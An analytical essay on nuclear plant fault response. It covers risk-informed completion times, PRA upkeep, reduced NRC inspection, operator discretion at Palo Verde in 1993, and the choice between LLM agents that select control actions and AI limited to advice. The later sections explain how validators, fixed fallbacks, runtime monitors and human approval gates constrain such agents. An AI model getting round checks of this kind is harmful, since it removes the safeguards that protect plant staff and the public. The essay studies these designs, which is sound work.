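An unplanned failure may be the first sign of a common-cause failure, so the staff have to investigate whether the same fault affects the other train. If they have not finished by the front stop, they can continue by either including the higher chance of a shared failure in the calculation or taking extra risk management actions that support the surviving equipment and, where practicable, make an accident that needs it less likely.

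These options can give very different time limits. Suppose the 20-day RICT was based on a 1% chance of the second pump failing, and nearly all the added risk came from accidents in which it did fail. If 1 failure in 20 is shared, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 6% until somebody has checked. The added frequency is then about six times as high, and the RICT falls from 20 days to between 3 and 4. This is shorter than the front stop, so the crew would get no extension.

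If the staff choose extra precautions, the time limit stays at 20 days. They might postpone all work on the second pump and its power supply, which is sensible because it prevents new faults, but it does nothing about a fault the pump already has. This is probably the weakest part of the programme, because the model licence text allows the more generous option when the staff know least. The text also sets no separate deadline for finishing the investigation.

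The staff have the whole front stop to investigate, and 7 days should often be enough for a pump that they can start and watch. Once they establish that the second pump is healthy, the problem disappears. A design error or a batch of bad parts could take longer to rule out.

### Whether the PRA matches the plant

A RICT can become wrong if its PRA is not kept up to date. A fixed limit does not have this problem, though it may be poorly chosen. The PRA has to represent the plant as built and as operated, which changes whenever engineers install a valve or rewrite a procedure. The NRC requires an independent review of the PRA before approving a programme, and updates at least every two refuelling cycles afterwards. However, an NRC working group found that after approval and any first inspection, inspectors had no follow-up activity for checking that the PRA still matched the plant.

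To help fill the gap, NRC staff visited eight sites that had volunteered. NRC reports that the plants generally maintained their PRAs well enough to support their programmes. The staff also found that some plants relied on the skill and personal contacts of their PRA engineers to learn about changes in operations and maintenance. Three of the potential problems they noted show how a PRA can fall out of step with its plant:

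- At one plant, a modification had created a common drain between the rooms of two types of emergency feedwater pump. Valves were supposed to stop a flood from spreading between them, but the PRA left out the chance that the valves would fail to close.
- Another plant had added two backup diesel generators, whose controller required both to be running before it would connect them. The PRA counted one as sufficient. For one to work alone, operators would have to override the controller, and the PRA omitted the chance that they would fail to do so.
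- A third plant had last updated its failure data in 2016. It explained that its staff had been busy introducing RICTs and another risk-informed programme. They judged the effect of the old data on overall core damage frequency to be small, but did not examine the effect on RICTs.

The NRC classed these as potential issues and found no violations. Eight volunteer plants are also a poor basis for estimating how common such errors are, and plants with badly neglected PRAs would have had little reason to invite the regulator in.

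Even so, an error that is unimportant on average can matter for a RICT, as the diesel example shows. In normal operation, the backup pair is a last resort, so omitting a human action from the risk calculation hardly changes the yearly figure. If one of the main emergency generators is out for three weeks, the plant depends much more on the backup pair, and the same omission could make the RICT too long. A small change in the third plant's overall figure was therefore not enough to show that its RICTs were sound.

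In its model evaluation, NRC replies that most uncertainties have little influence on the result, because they affect the normal and degraded configurations in a similar way. This is true of an error that adds the same amount to both, since subtraction removes it, but not of an error that multiplies both. If all the frequencies in a PRA are half their true values, the difference between them is also half its true value, and the RICT is twice as long as it should be. A crew that used the whole 20 days would then have accumulated a risk of 2 in 100,000.

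The 30-day back stop gives some protection. In the example with a formula time of 73 days, the plant accumulates only about 4 in a million of added risk by day 30, so the PRA could understate that risk by a factor of 2.4 before the true figure reached the limit. The 20-day RICT has no such margin. NRC also asks plant staff to identify the assumptions that matter most and to address them with risk management actions, but staff can do this only for assumptions they have noticed.

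### Pressure to keep the plant running

Defenders of fixed rules value a deadline set by people with no stake in this week's output, whereas the company that sells the electricity calculates the RICT. The times can drift upwards without anyone falsifying anything. Staff decide whether a damaged pump is still functional, whether a fault is isolated, which precautions to take and when to update the PRA, and in each case one answer keeps the plant running longer. If they lean slightly towards that answer each time, the RICT can end up much longer than a disinterested engineer would allow.

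Plants can also use the programme for planned work. A maintenance manager with a 10-day job and a 7-day front stop can schedule the job while the reactor is running, subject to the risk limits. This may be reasonable, because the staff can prepare for a planned outage and choose a quiet week. But an extension once meant for awkward repairs could become part of the normal timetable.

Advocates can reply that the limits on risk are as fixed as the old time limits. A manager who wants a longer outage has to change an input, and the record will include who changed it and why. Fixed deadlines can also be negotiated. NRC can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, agreeing not to enforce a licence condition for a limited time, for example when compliance would force a needless shutdown. With a published formula, the plant and its regulator have less to negotiate as a deadline runs out.

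Plant records would be better evidence of drift than either argument. They show how often a plant goes past its front stops, by how many days and with how much accumulated risk. Each plant has to keep these figures for its 52-week total, and inspectors have to check them. A plant that uses one or two RICTs a year after unexpected failures is keeping the programme for exceptional cases. If a plant uses more RICTs each year, mostly for planned outages, its managers have probably come to treat 30 days as the normal limit.

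Results for the whole industry are a weaker test. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a February paper to NRC's commissioners, reported that accident precursors (events and equipment failures that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage) fell by about 60% over 25 years. Plants began using RICTs during that period, evidently without reversing the trend. But King, the agency's executive director for operations, credits the industry's better performance to causes such as plant modifications and improved maintenance. Those gains could hide a small rise in risk from longer outages.

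### Fewer hours of inspection

The replies to both objections depend on somebody outside the plant checking its work. Instructions that took effect on 1 September 2026 tell NRC inspectors how to check RICTs. Inspectors should confirm that the surviving equipment still works, that the reasons for calling a damaged train functional are credible, and that the baseline run assumes no maintenance. A baseline that already includes some equipment outages makes the added risk look smaller. Inspectors should also consider walking through the plant to see whether equipment that the PRA counts as available really is.

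Inspectors do not check every RICT. Their instructions direct them towards new PRA methods and changed assumptions, and suggest that a RICT with a margin of more than a factor of ten may not be worth the time. This is a sensible way to ration effort, provided that the inspector allows for serious errors when judging the margin, as NRC advises. If the inspector accepts the calculated margin, a PRA that omits a failure can make the margin look large enough that nobody checks the RICT.

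Meanwhile, NRC is reducing inspection overall. King recommended changes that, with others already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The commissioners approved his recommendations on 25 March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* shows that the 38% also includes reductions made in 2025 and others proposed for security inspections. A typical site with two pressurised-water reactors had been receiving 2,012 hours a year, so a cut of that size would leave about 1,250.

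The cut did not include the inspection procedure that covers RICTs. King recommended keeping its range of 12 to 22 samples a year at a two-reactor site and slightly increasing its hours. But the extra hours have to cover work from a maintenance procedure that NRC is abolishing, so inspectors may have no more time for RICTs than before. Since July 2025, NRC has also told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples instead of the middle of the range. Those 12 samples cover all kinds of maintenance risk, and some may not involve a RICT.

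NRC has changed its checks on the PRA twice in 2026. In May it added a review of whether selected parts of the PRA match the plant, which addresses the gap its working group had found. In September it stopped recommending a fixed number of these deeper reviews and told inspectors to do them where plant changes and circumstances warrant. The regulator has replaced a number with judgement in its own work, with the same advantage of flexibility and the same danger that a busy inspector will find few reviews warranted.

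In Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh defended the overall reduction, saying that it reflects the industry's high level of safety and lets both sides concentrate on what matters most. King cited the fall in precursors and said that emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their number in the programme's first five years. He acknowledged that such trends cannot show exactly how many inspection hours a plant needs. At least two resident inspectors will remain at every site.

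Critics doubt that good results under the old level of inspection justify a lower one. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found significant safety problems that plants had missed. Allison MacFarlane, a former chair of the agency, compared the dangers of a weakened regulator with those in Japan before the Fukushima accident, where the operating company's own inspections had overlooked safety problems. A letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September supports efficient, risk-informed regulation but questions whether the NRC has assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

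The comparison with Fukushima is a warning about regulators in general and has little bearing on RICTs in particular. For this programme, the skill of the inspectors may matter as much as their hours. An inspector can check a 7-day limit with a calendar, but NRC staff had to compare an engineering change with the emergency procedures and the PRA to find the missing operator action at the plant with the backup diesels. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that those who left were the most experienced.

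## The case for operator discretion

A risk-informed completion time changes how long a crew has to act, but the licence still specifies the action. Defenders of operator discretion want the crew to have a say in the action too. They would keep written procedures, but they argue that these work because skilled people adapt them, by skipping a step that doesn't fit or adding one that the writers left out. On this view, a plant that forbids such changes loses some of its safety without anyone noticing.

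Roth and Massaiu came to this view by watching crews in simulators. Others came to it through resilience engineering, which studies how people keep a system working when conditions depart from the plan. Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, contrasts work as rule-writers imagine it with work as people on shift do it. *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006) reports that Sidney Dekker, another leading figure in the field, believes organisations must understand why the two differ. On this view, organisations should find out why staff departed from a procedure before reprimanding them.

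### From unlisted failures to unlisted actions

The argument starts from the claim that failures combine in ways nobody listed in advance. Massaiu cites reviews of significant events at nuclear plants. Most of these events involved untypical conditions, such as misleading instruments, plant states that the procedures did not cover, or more equipment out of service than the safety analysis had assumed. A plant that has already lost a channel is closer to exceeding that assumption than one with full redundancy, and its crew may be the first to discover that an instruction doesn't suit the remaining equipment.

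An action that a procedure does not name may still serve the procedure's purpose. In one of the Halden simulations, crews had to lower the coolant pressure while heaters that had started automatically were pushing it back up. Switching off the heaters clearly served that purpose, and crews from some plants did so without hesitation. A crew from another plant kept searching its procedures for a line that would justify it.

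Written instructions can also contradict each other. Carvalho and colleagues observed five crews from one plant for 40 hours, 16 of them in a simulator. During a planned shutdown, the task plan scheduled instrument tests to start just after the reactor trip at 23:30. But the test procedure required a cold reactor, and cooling takes at least another six hours, so the crew could not follow both. The supervisor sent a technician to find out which conditions the test really needed.

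Defenders add that only someone who understands the plant will notice such a mismatch in time, since the crew may have only minutes. Roth and colleagues saw crews reason both about what was wrong with the plant and about whether their current procedure would get them to the necessary action soon enough. Some realised that they were in an unproductive loop and found another written route out of it. A crew that only reads and executes steps cannot tell that it is in a loop.

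### Palo Verde, 14 March 1993

The tube rupture at Palo Verde is a standard example of a crew understanding more than its procedures allowed it to use. At 04:34 a steam generator tube in Unit 2 burst and leaked about 240 gallons (910 litres) of coolant a minute. A radiation monitor on the steam line alarmed almost at once. The operators saw pressure and level falling in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. Within a minute or two they had checked the turbine load and coolant temperature and knew coolant was escaping somewhere. Several suspected a tube, though they also had to consider a gas-removal unit that had started that night and a relief valve that already leaked. At 04:47 they tripped the reactor.

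The crew then worked through a diagnostic logic tree, a set of branching questions that leads to the right procedure. The branch for a tube rupture depended on whether certain radiation monitors were in alarm at that moment. None was, and NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993) explains why:

- The steam-line monitor had apparently responded to nitrogen-16, a short-lived isotope that a reactor produces only while it is running. Its alarm cleared soon after the trip.
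- The blowdown monitors check water drained from the steam generators. The automatic signal that seals the containment had closed their lines.
- Engineers had set the condenser exhaust monitor to alarm at a radiation dose calculated for the site boundary, so it would have been slow to detect a rupture. It was also reading only a quarter to a sixth of the true level.

The plant appeared to have redundant ways of detecting a rupture, but its own shutdown had silenced two of them.

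The crew went through the tree twice. Both times it led to the procedure for an uncomplicated trip, which they could not use because the pressuriser level was too low. At 05:02 they turned to the functional recovery procedure, which restores safety functions when a crew has no diagnosis. One of its steps checked again for a rupture, but the monitors were still quiet. About five minutes later, two independent monitors alarmed. The crew knew about the alarms, but the plant's rules did not let them repeat the step, or diagnose the event again until they had met all the conditions for leaving the procedure. They diagnosed the rupture at 06:40 and isolated the steam generator at 07:28, nearly three hours after the tube burst. No detectable radioactivity left the site.

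Massaiu treats the move to functional recovery as the crew's own initiative, but NRC inspectors found that the procedures required it once the logic tree had failed to identify the event. The crew got a second chance to diagnose the event when they met the ordinary exit conditions.

Palo Verde shows the harm of withholding discretion more clearly than the benefit of using it. About 70 minutes passed between the second of the two alarms and the diagnosis. The inspectors attributed part of the delay to strict compliance with procedures, and found that the longer response let more radioactivity escape into the steam system. But discretion also caused some of the delay. Managers decided to hold the shift change before isolating the steam generator, because the plant was stable and they wanted a fresh crew.

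The crew did use its judgement well in smaller ways. Before the trip, the assistant shift supervisor acted on his suspicion and had an operator carry out part of the procedure for a tube leak, closing routes through which steam could escape outdoors. The inspectors thought early steps like this may have prevented a release.

Another choice involved a component that was already out of service. The plant had isolated one of its pressuriser spray valves, which help lower the pressure, because it leaked. When the emergency procedure called for stopping one coolant pump in each loop, the operator picked the pump associated with the isolated valve, so the working valve kept its flow. A written rule could have specified the same choice, but only if the people who wrote it had considered an isolated spray valve.

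### What the law allows

Sections 50.54(x) and (y) of the NRC's regulations give reactor crews in the United States a limited right to depart from the licence. In an emergency, a crew may take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action offering adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Newer licensing rules for commercial reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, contain the same test.

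At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before the crew acts, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The newer rules let a generally licensed reactor operator approve it at plants whose designs don't rely on operators to limit an accident. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.72, requires the plant to notify the NRC within an hour.

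Pilots have a broader power. The pilot is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft under section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules (Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot doesn't need prior approval or to have ruled out a permitted alternative, and must send a written report only if the head of the FAA requests one. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *AIM* (2015), a manual of flight information and procedures.

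The difference makes sense, since an airline captain in flight can't wait to find a colleague with the right licence. It also shows how little the reactor clause offers people who want discretion as a normal part of the job. The Palo Verde crew could hardly have relied on the clause, because they believed that functional recovery was protecting the public and so had no ground for saying that a departure was immediately needed. The clause suits emergencies in which the permitted actions are plainly inadequate. Defenders of discretion are at least as concerned with cases where the permitted action works but takes too long.

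### Hindsight, blame and bad rules

Critics object that people remember the departures from procedure that worked. The retelling of Palo Verde supports them, because it presents a step that the procedures required as an example of innovation. Hindsight also makes the crew seem more certain than they were. Most of the operators had concluded early on that a tube had probably ruptured, but they told the inspectors that they feared making a different accident worse if they were wrong. That fear was reasonable, because there were several other possible explanations.

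The best way to answer the charge that supporters of discretion remember only its successes is to count every departure from procedure, good and bad. Massaiu reports a Halden study that did this and found that most departures helped the plant, though a substantial minority did not.

The failures can be ordinary. During the shutdown that Carvalho and colleagues observed, the crew needed steam from one of two boilers. The paperwork correctly listed boiler 1 as available, but an operator had heard about a scaffold next to it, which the paperwork did not mention. He apparently doubted the paperwork and chose boiler 2, which the previous shift had not tested, and it failed to start. He went to look at the scaffold and reported half an hour later that it was no obstacle. His local knowledge had led him to choose the worse of the two boilers.

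Discretion can also blur responsibility. If operators may depart from the written rules, a company can blame them whenever things go badly, whether they departed or complied. The legal clauses deal with this by requiring a particular person to approve the action beforehand, or by making the pilot responsible. Defenders of discretion can add that managers also use rules to avoid blame. Carvalho and colleagues cite van der Schaaf's view that organisations often write rules only to protect management from legal action. This shows that fixed rules have the same problem, but it doesn't solve it for discretion.

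A more serious worry is that skilled operators hide bad rules. Carvalho and colleagues quote Hatchuel (1994), who observed that when operators rearrange their tasks to make a procedure work, the people who wrote it take the result as proof that it was sound. At Palo Verde the crew followed the procedure, so inspectors could see that its logic tree ignored alarms that had sounded a few minutes earlier. Wong (1993) records that the plant changed the question at fault and by November was reporting to NRC on a programme to rewrite its emergency procedures. If the crew had quietly gone straight to the tube rupture procedure at 05:02, the faulty tree might have stayed in use.

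Defenders of discretion can answer that it should not take a three-hour leak to find a drafting error. If a crew departs from the procedure and reports it, the procedure writers get the same information sooner. This works only if crews report small departures as well as emergencies, which they are unlikely to do if they expect punishment. To allow discretion without leaving faults hidden, a plant would have to treat each report first as a sign of a possible defect in the procedure.

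### Training in the purpose of each step

Defenders of discretion concede that some crews don't know enough to depart safely from procedures. Massaiu attributes poor decisions in the Halden study to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how a plant behaves during accidents, including the physics of heat transfer. Simulator training typically concentrates on the first hour or so after a fault, when the written guidance is most detailed. Crews get little practice with the later stages, or with several failures and unreliable instruments at once, when they are most likely to need their own judgement.

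The usual proposal is to teach operators what each step is for and what it assumes. Palo Verde shows what this would involve. The plant owners' group advised diagnosing a rupture from radioactivity in the steam plant. Palo Verde's procedure writers narrowed this to radiation alarms, and neither they nor the reactor's manufacturer recorded the change as a deviation. Simulator sessions then taught operators to expect an alarm within two or three minutes.

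An operator who knew the original purpose, and that a trip stops the production of nitrogen-16, would have realised that a silent steam-line monitor proved very little. The crew might then have reopened the blowdown lines to get a reading and waited about nine minutes for contaminated water to reach the detector. But Roth and colleagues, like Massaiu, studied crews with their existing training, so the results don't show how much this kind of teaching would improve decisions.

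After Three Mile Island, the industry created the post of shift technical advisor, an engineer meant to give the control room crew an independent view of an accident. Massaiu reports that in practice these advisors often help the crew comply with the procedures instead. Three of them came to the Palo Verde control room, the first at about 05:00. They monitored safety functions and handled communications, but the inspectors could not identify any key part they played in the response.

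Lack of time may be part of the reason. In earlier trials that Roth and colleagues describe, small crews of training instructors did most of their diagnosing when the procedures required little of them. The researchers gave the same accidents to an early AI program that simulated an operator's reasoning but was not tied to the procedures in the same way. The program detected disturbances sooner than the crews did and traced the implications more thoroughly. Freeing one crew member from the procedures to think about the plant might therefore help. But the result also weakens the claim that only a person can spot the mismatch in time.

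## The case for AI agents that choose, and for AI confined to advice

The AI program in Roth and colleagues' early trials had no control over a plant. Some engineers now want an AI agent to choose and carry out the response to a fault, while others would use similar software only to advise the crew.

Supporters of agent discretion argue that equipment can fail in too many combinations for any table to list a response to each. A system with 50 components has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 possible sets of three. A crew can reason about an unlisted combination, but it can watch only some of the remaining signals while it works through a procedure. An agent can read all of them, record how each changes, and compare several plans. It can also test a plan on a simulator before carrying it out, which a crew rarely has time to do in an accident.

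At Palo Verde, an agent free to revise its diagnosis could have done so when the radiation alarms sounded, more than an hour before the crew revised theirs. Supporters can add that an agent would be most useful after a reactor has shut down, when a table of fixed responses has no default action left.

### Active fault-tolerant control

Fault-tolerant control keeps a process safe while something in it is broken. A passive design has enough margin to tolerate the fault without changing anything. An active design detects the fault, identifies the failed part, and changes the controller's settings or the plant's configuration. Engineers usually write those changes in advance, so conventional active control is a fast, automatic fixed response.

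Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, call the conventional methods indispensable for faults that designers anticipated. For other faults, they propose using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in a loop with five steps:

1. Monitoring software detects a fault and reports what it is.
2. The system retrieves the relevant facts about the plant and adds them to the model's instructions.
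3. The model proposes an action.
4. A separate program, the validator, accepts or rejects it.
5. If the validator accepts the action, the system carries it out. If not, the model gets the reason and tries again. After a set number of attempts, a fixed safety response takes over.

Under the tutorial's rule, the model "never holds execution authority", because its proposals must pass the validator before they can reach the plant. But no person has to approve the action. The model therefore has discretion over what to do, within limits that engineers have built into the validator, but not over whether to respond.

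The validator can check a proposed action in two ways. A symbolic check compares the action with a description of the plant, for example to confirm that a named valve exists and that the next operating state is reachable. This takes almost no time but cannot show whether a permitted temperature is achievable with a half-blocked cooler. To find that out, the validator copies the plant's current state into a simulator, applies the action and examines the result. Simulation takes longer, so it allows fewer attempts.

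### A mixing plant and a chemical reactor

In *From Detection to Action* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested this design on two simulated plants. The first reproduces a laboratory mixing unit in Hamburg. Three tanks fill with liquid, which a pump then moves to a fourth. A bypass pump provides a second route, so the unit still has partial redundancy if it loses the main pump. The control is open-loop, meaning the agents choose the next stage of the sequence and switch pumps and valves on or off.

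The second plant is a stirred-tank chemical reactor, in which two substances react and release heat as liquid flows through. Three conventional closed-loop controllers continuously adjust the inflow, liquid level and temperature, and the agents can change only the controllers' targets.

The researchers described each plant in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It records which equipment performs which function, which operating states can follow one another, what conditions each change requires, and what each fault affects. One agent uses the graph to choose a route to a safe operating state, and another turns the route into commands. A simulation runs the commands with the same fault present. Fixed rules then check the result against operating limits, recovery time and interlocks, which are automatic blocks on unsafe combinations of equipment.

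The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, two small, cheap models from OpenAI. Each model faced each fault ten times.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: main pump failed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: main pump weakened | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: blockage | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
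| Mixing unit: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: heat transfer reduced by fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: outlet pump weakened | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper gives totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing unit, but the five faults account for only 50 runs per model. The other ten runs may be the fault-free trials the researchers ran first.

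GPT-4o-mini made two kinds of mistake on the mixing unit. When the main pump was weak, the planning agent correctly avoided it, but the second agent switched it on anyway along with the right equipment. When a sensor was faulty, the planning agent wrongly chose the bypass although the normal route still worked, and the second agent carried out that plan without error. In these two scenarios, the validator's feedback fixed fewer than half of the runs that needed correcting.

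The fouling fault called for a decision closer to those a shift manager faces. As heat transfer worsened, the cooling valve opened towards its limit and the temperature kept rising past the safety threshold. In the successful run that the researchers describe, the agent reduced the inflow so that the reaction produced less heat. The plant then ran steadily but made less product.

On the chemical reactor, the researchers counted a run as a failure if the agent used up its five attempts and the fixed fallback took over, even if the plant kept working. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two rejections on average before it found an acceptable plan, and GPT-4o-mini never recovered from a first rejection. Much of the safety therefore came from the validator and fallback, as the design intends.

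The method took an average of 33 to 41 seconds for the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds for the reactor. That would be fast enough when a nuclear crew has an hour to bypass or trip a lost channel, but it is far too slow for the trip itself. Vyas and colleagues rule out using the method where a process needs a response within milliseconds.

### What the trials leave open

Ten successes in ten runs are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on a given fault less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 52 seconds each, those runs would take less than two days of computing. It would be much harder to establish that the simulated faults resemble real ones.

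The agents in the trials also had a large advantage, because the researchers assumed that the monitoring software had already located the fault. The crews at Palo Verde and in Roth and colleagues' simulators had no such help. Vyas and colleagues write that a model without reliable information about the fault's location may keep proposing plausible actions that don't apply, and that the validator's feedback cannot fix this. They also acknowledge that the simulator can test a plan only against faults someone has already modelled.

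The main argument for agent discretion is that agents can respond to combinations of faults that no table lists. This argument is weaker for combinations that engineers have modelled well enough to simulate, because they could often write responses to those as well. An agent still has an advantage when the simulator includes each fault separately but nobody has considered them together. The trials did not test this, since each scenario had a single fault.

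The researchers also did not compare the agents with a conventional program on the same faults. In the mixing unit, the knowledge graph already held the correct set of pumps and valves for each state, so much of the task was lookup. Vyas and colleagues accept in the tutorial that an LLM is the wrong tool when the task reduces to a lookup or when there are few possible faults. A failed sensor channel in a reactor protection system fits that description. An agent would have more to contribute after the loss of a pump, because the crew then has more options.

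The validator is also less independent than it looks. The tutorial defines the validator's verdict as V(*x*, *a*, *K*, *M*), where *x* is the plant's state, *a* the proposed action, *K* the knowledge graph and *M* the model used for checking. The agent's proposal also depends on *x* and *K*. If the graph shows a valve in the wrong place, the agent may propose a bad action and a symbolic check may approve it for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure in software. A simulator built from separate data would give better protection. But at Palo Verde, an agent that tested its diagnosis on a simulator using the alarm timing taught in operator training could have wrongly ruled out the tube rupture, as the logic tree did.

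Some newer controllers respond to faults without diagnosing them. They use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes one for a craft whose thrusters can fail. During training, only the part of the software that scores each action receives data on which thrusters have failed. The part that chooses the action has to learn to work without that data. In use, the controller has no fault sensors. It succeeded in 70.2% of trials with four thrusters failed at once, which closed 84% of the gap between a controller trained without failures and one with perfect information about them.

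That success rate is impressive for adaptation but far too low for a safety function. A version that also estimated the fault for people to read had a rate 11 percentage points lower. With this design, a plant that wanted its operators to understand what the controller was responding to would have to accept worse performance.

The aircraft controller in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the more conventional approach. It can adapt to a rudder or ailerons stuck at any angle, but it needs as input which surface has stuck and at what angle. A separate diagnostic system would supply this, for instance by comparing the commanded position with the measured one. If the position sensor fails instead of the rudder, the controller could start compensating for a fault that doesn't exist.

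### Advice that passes through a risk gate

People who want to confine AI to advice object to relying on an agent to recognise when its plan is wrong, even if it may find a plan faster than a crew. A language model can invent a component or misread a procedure, and its errors may look as convincing as its good answers. If the model only advises, an operator who knows the plant has a chance of catching such an error before it has any effect. The operator also has a licence and can explain the decision to an inspector afterwards.

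Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, present a detailed design of this kind for digital control rooms, where operators reach the controls through layers of screens. The system watches the operator as well as the plant. It uses two estimates to decide how much help the software may give:

- *Time.* A computer model of human thought and movement simulates the operator finding the right screen, reading it and acting. From this the system estimates the chance that the operator will run out of time.
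- *Error.* A language model assesses conditions such as stress and the complexity of the task, and uses them to estimate the chance of a mistake.

The time estimate is a spread of possible durations around a median. Xiao and colleagues use a log-normal distribution with a shape parameter of 0.28. If the median for a step is 37 seconds, that spread gives the operator about a 4% chance of missing a 60-second deadline and a 25% chance of missing a 45-second one.

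A "governance safety gate" combines the two estimates into a single risk and compares it with a preset limit. If the risk is low, the software may help with small tasks such as moving between screens. If it is high, the software may only suggest an action and explain the risk, and the operator must approve the action first.

The gate requires more human approval just when the operator is overloaded and has the least attention to give it. If 5% of the software's suggestions are wrong, an operator who catches four in five of the errors lets through errors in 1% of all suggestions, but one who is too busy to catch more than one in five lets them through in 4%. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, would push the figure higher.

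In addition, the gate estimates the operator's chance of error, not the chance that the advice is bad for the plant. Xiao and colleagues guard against bad advice mainly by tying suggestions to written procedures. That helps against invented steps but gives little protection when the procedure itself doesn't suit the damaged plant. The language model's assessment can also take up to 150 seconds, and the operator's workload may have changed completely by then.

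The researchers tested parts of the system with graduate students rather than licensed operators. The students carried out shutdown procedures on a full-scope simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, and were rewarded for speed to put them under pressure. The paper gives the number of students as three in one passage and six in another. Six is more likely, since three people working for 20 to 40 minutes each could not have produced the reported 3 hours of data.

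The system's predictions of task times and workload agreed closely with the students' mouse records and questionnaires, which supports the model of the operator. The researchers did not compare students who had the advice with students who lacked it, so there is no evidence yet that the gate improves decisions.

### Software that carries out the written steps

Plants could also let software carry out a procedure without letting it choose the response. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this on the same reactor simulator. The system matches each written instruction to a map of the control-room screens, finds the path to the right display, and makes the necessary clicks.

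Their test had 29 checks in five groups. A typical instruction was to open a certain screen and confirm that a pressure was 13.86 MPa. Six graduate students did the checks by hand, and the software was faster in every comparison. The students made two errors on one of the readings. Their sessions match those in the *NuHF-Claw* paper in length and total time, so both papers may describe the same experiment.

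These results show that software can find and read values quickly when a plant is working normally. None of the tasks included a broken sensor or pump, and the researchers had built the map by hand for selected screens. The software would need a new map whenever engineers changed a display.

Defenders of fixed responses have good reason to favor this approach, because it removes slips and delays without adding a new decision-maker. It would also carry over every fault in the procedure. At Palo Verde, it would have followed the logic tree to the same wrong branch in seconds. Defenders of operator discretion could still support it, because a crew that spends less time hunting for readings has more time to think about what they mean.

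### A fixed response at the boundary

Runtime assurance is a compromise between agent discretion and fixed responses. A capable but unverified controller runs the plant while a simple, verified monitor checks a few safety limits. If the plant gets too close to a limit, the monitor disconnects the controller and starts a response that engineers have tested in advance. An agent acting as the controller can choose freely within those limits, and nobody has to prove that all its choices are good.

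The design in *From Detection to Action* also has a fixed fallback, but mainly checks each plan before use. A plan can pass that check and still go wrong if the plant behaves differently from the simulator. For slow actions, Vyas and colleagues recommend also comparing the plant's actual path with the predicted one during the action. A runtime monitor adds a final safeguard that doesn't depend on the prediction.

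*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test rig at Texas A&M University with a similar division of authority. Electric heaters replace nuclear fuel in a set of connected fluid loops. A language model interprets the readings and gives operators recommendations, and a neural network predicts future temperatures and the control actions needed. A conventional industrial controller runs the safety interlocks.

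The boundary must be some distance from the real limit, because sensors are inexact and the fallback takes time to work. Suppose the fluid in such a rig must stay below 120 °C. It heats by up to 0.5 °C a second and keeps heating for 10 seconds after the fallback cuts the power, so it can rise another 5 °C. The rig's thermometers are accurate to within 1 °C. The fallback must therefore start when the reading reaches 114 °C.

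Now suppose the thermometer fails and software has to estimate the temperature from other readings. The neural network on the Texas rig had a root-mean-square error of 1.42 °C. A safety boundary has to allow for errors well above that. A margin of three times that figure, about 4.3 °C, would lower the boundary to 110.7 °C. Even this may be too high if the fault has put the rig in a state missing from the network's training data.

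The fallback may need equipment that has also failed. If a cooling pump has failed and the temperature keeps rising for 20 seconds instead of 10, the boundary with a working thermometer is 109 °C.

| State of the rig | Allowance for further heating | Allowance for measurement error | Fallback starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 5 °C | 1 °C | 114 °C |
| Thermometer lost | 5 °C | 4.3 °C | 110.7 °C |
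| Cooling pump lost | 10 °C | 1 °C | 109 °C |
| Both lost | 10 °C | 4.3 °C | 105.7 °C |

If the rig normally runs at 105 °C, the agent has a margin of 9 °C when nothing has failed and less than 1 °C after both failures. Runtime assurance therefore gives an agent the least freedom when several channels are out, which is when supporters of agents most want to use them. An operator could regain some margin by reducing power before the agent starts work.

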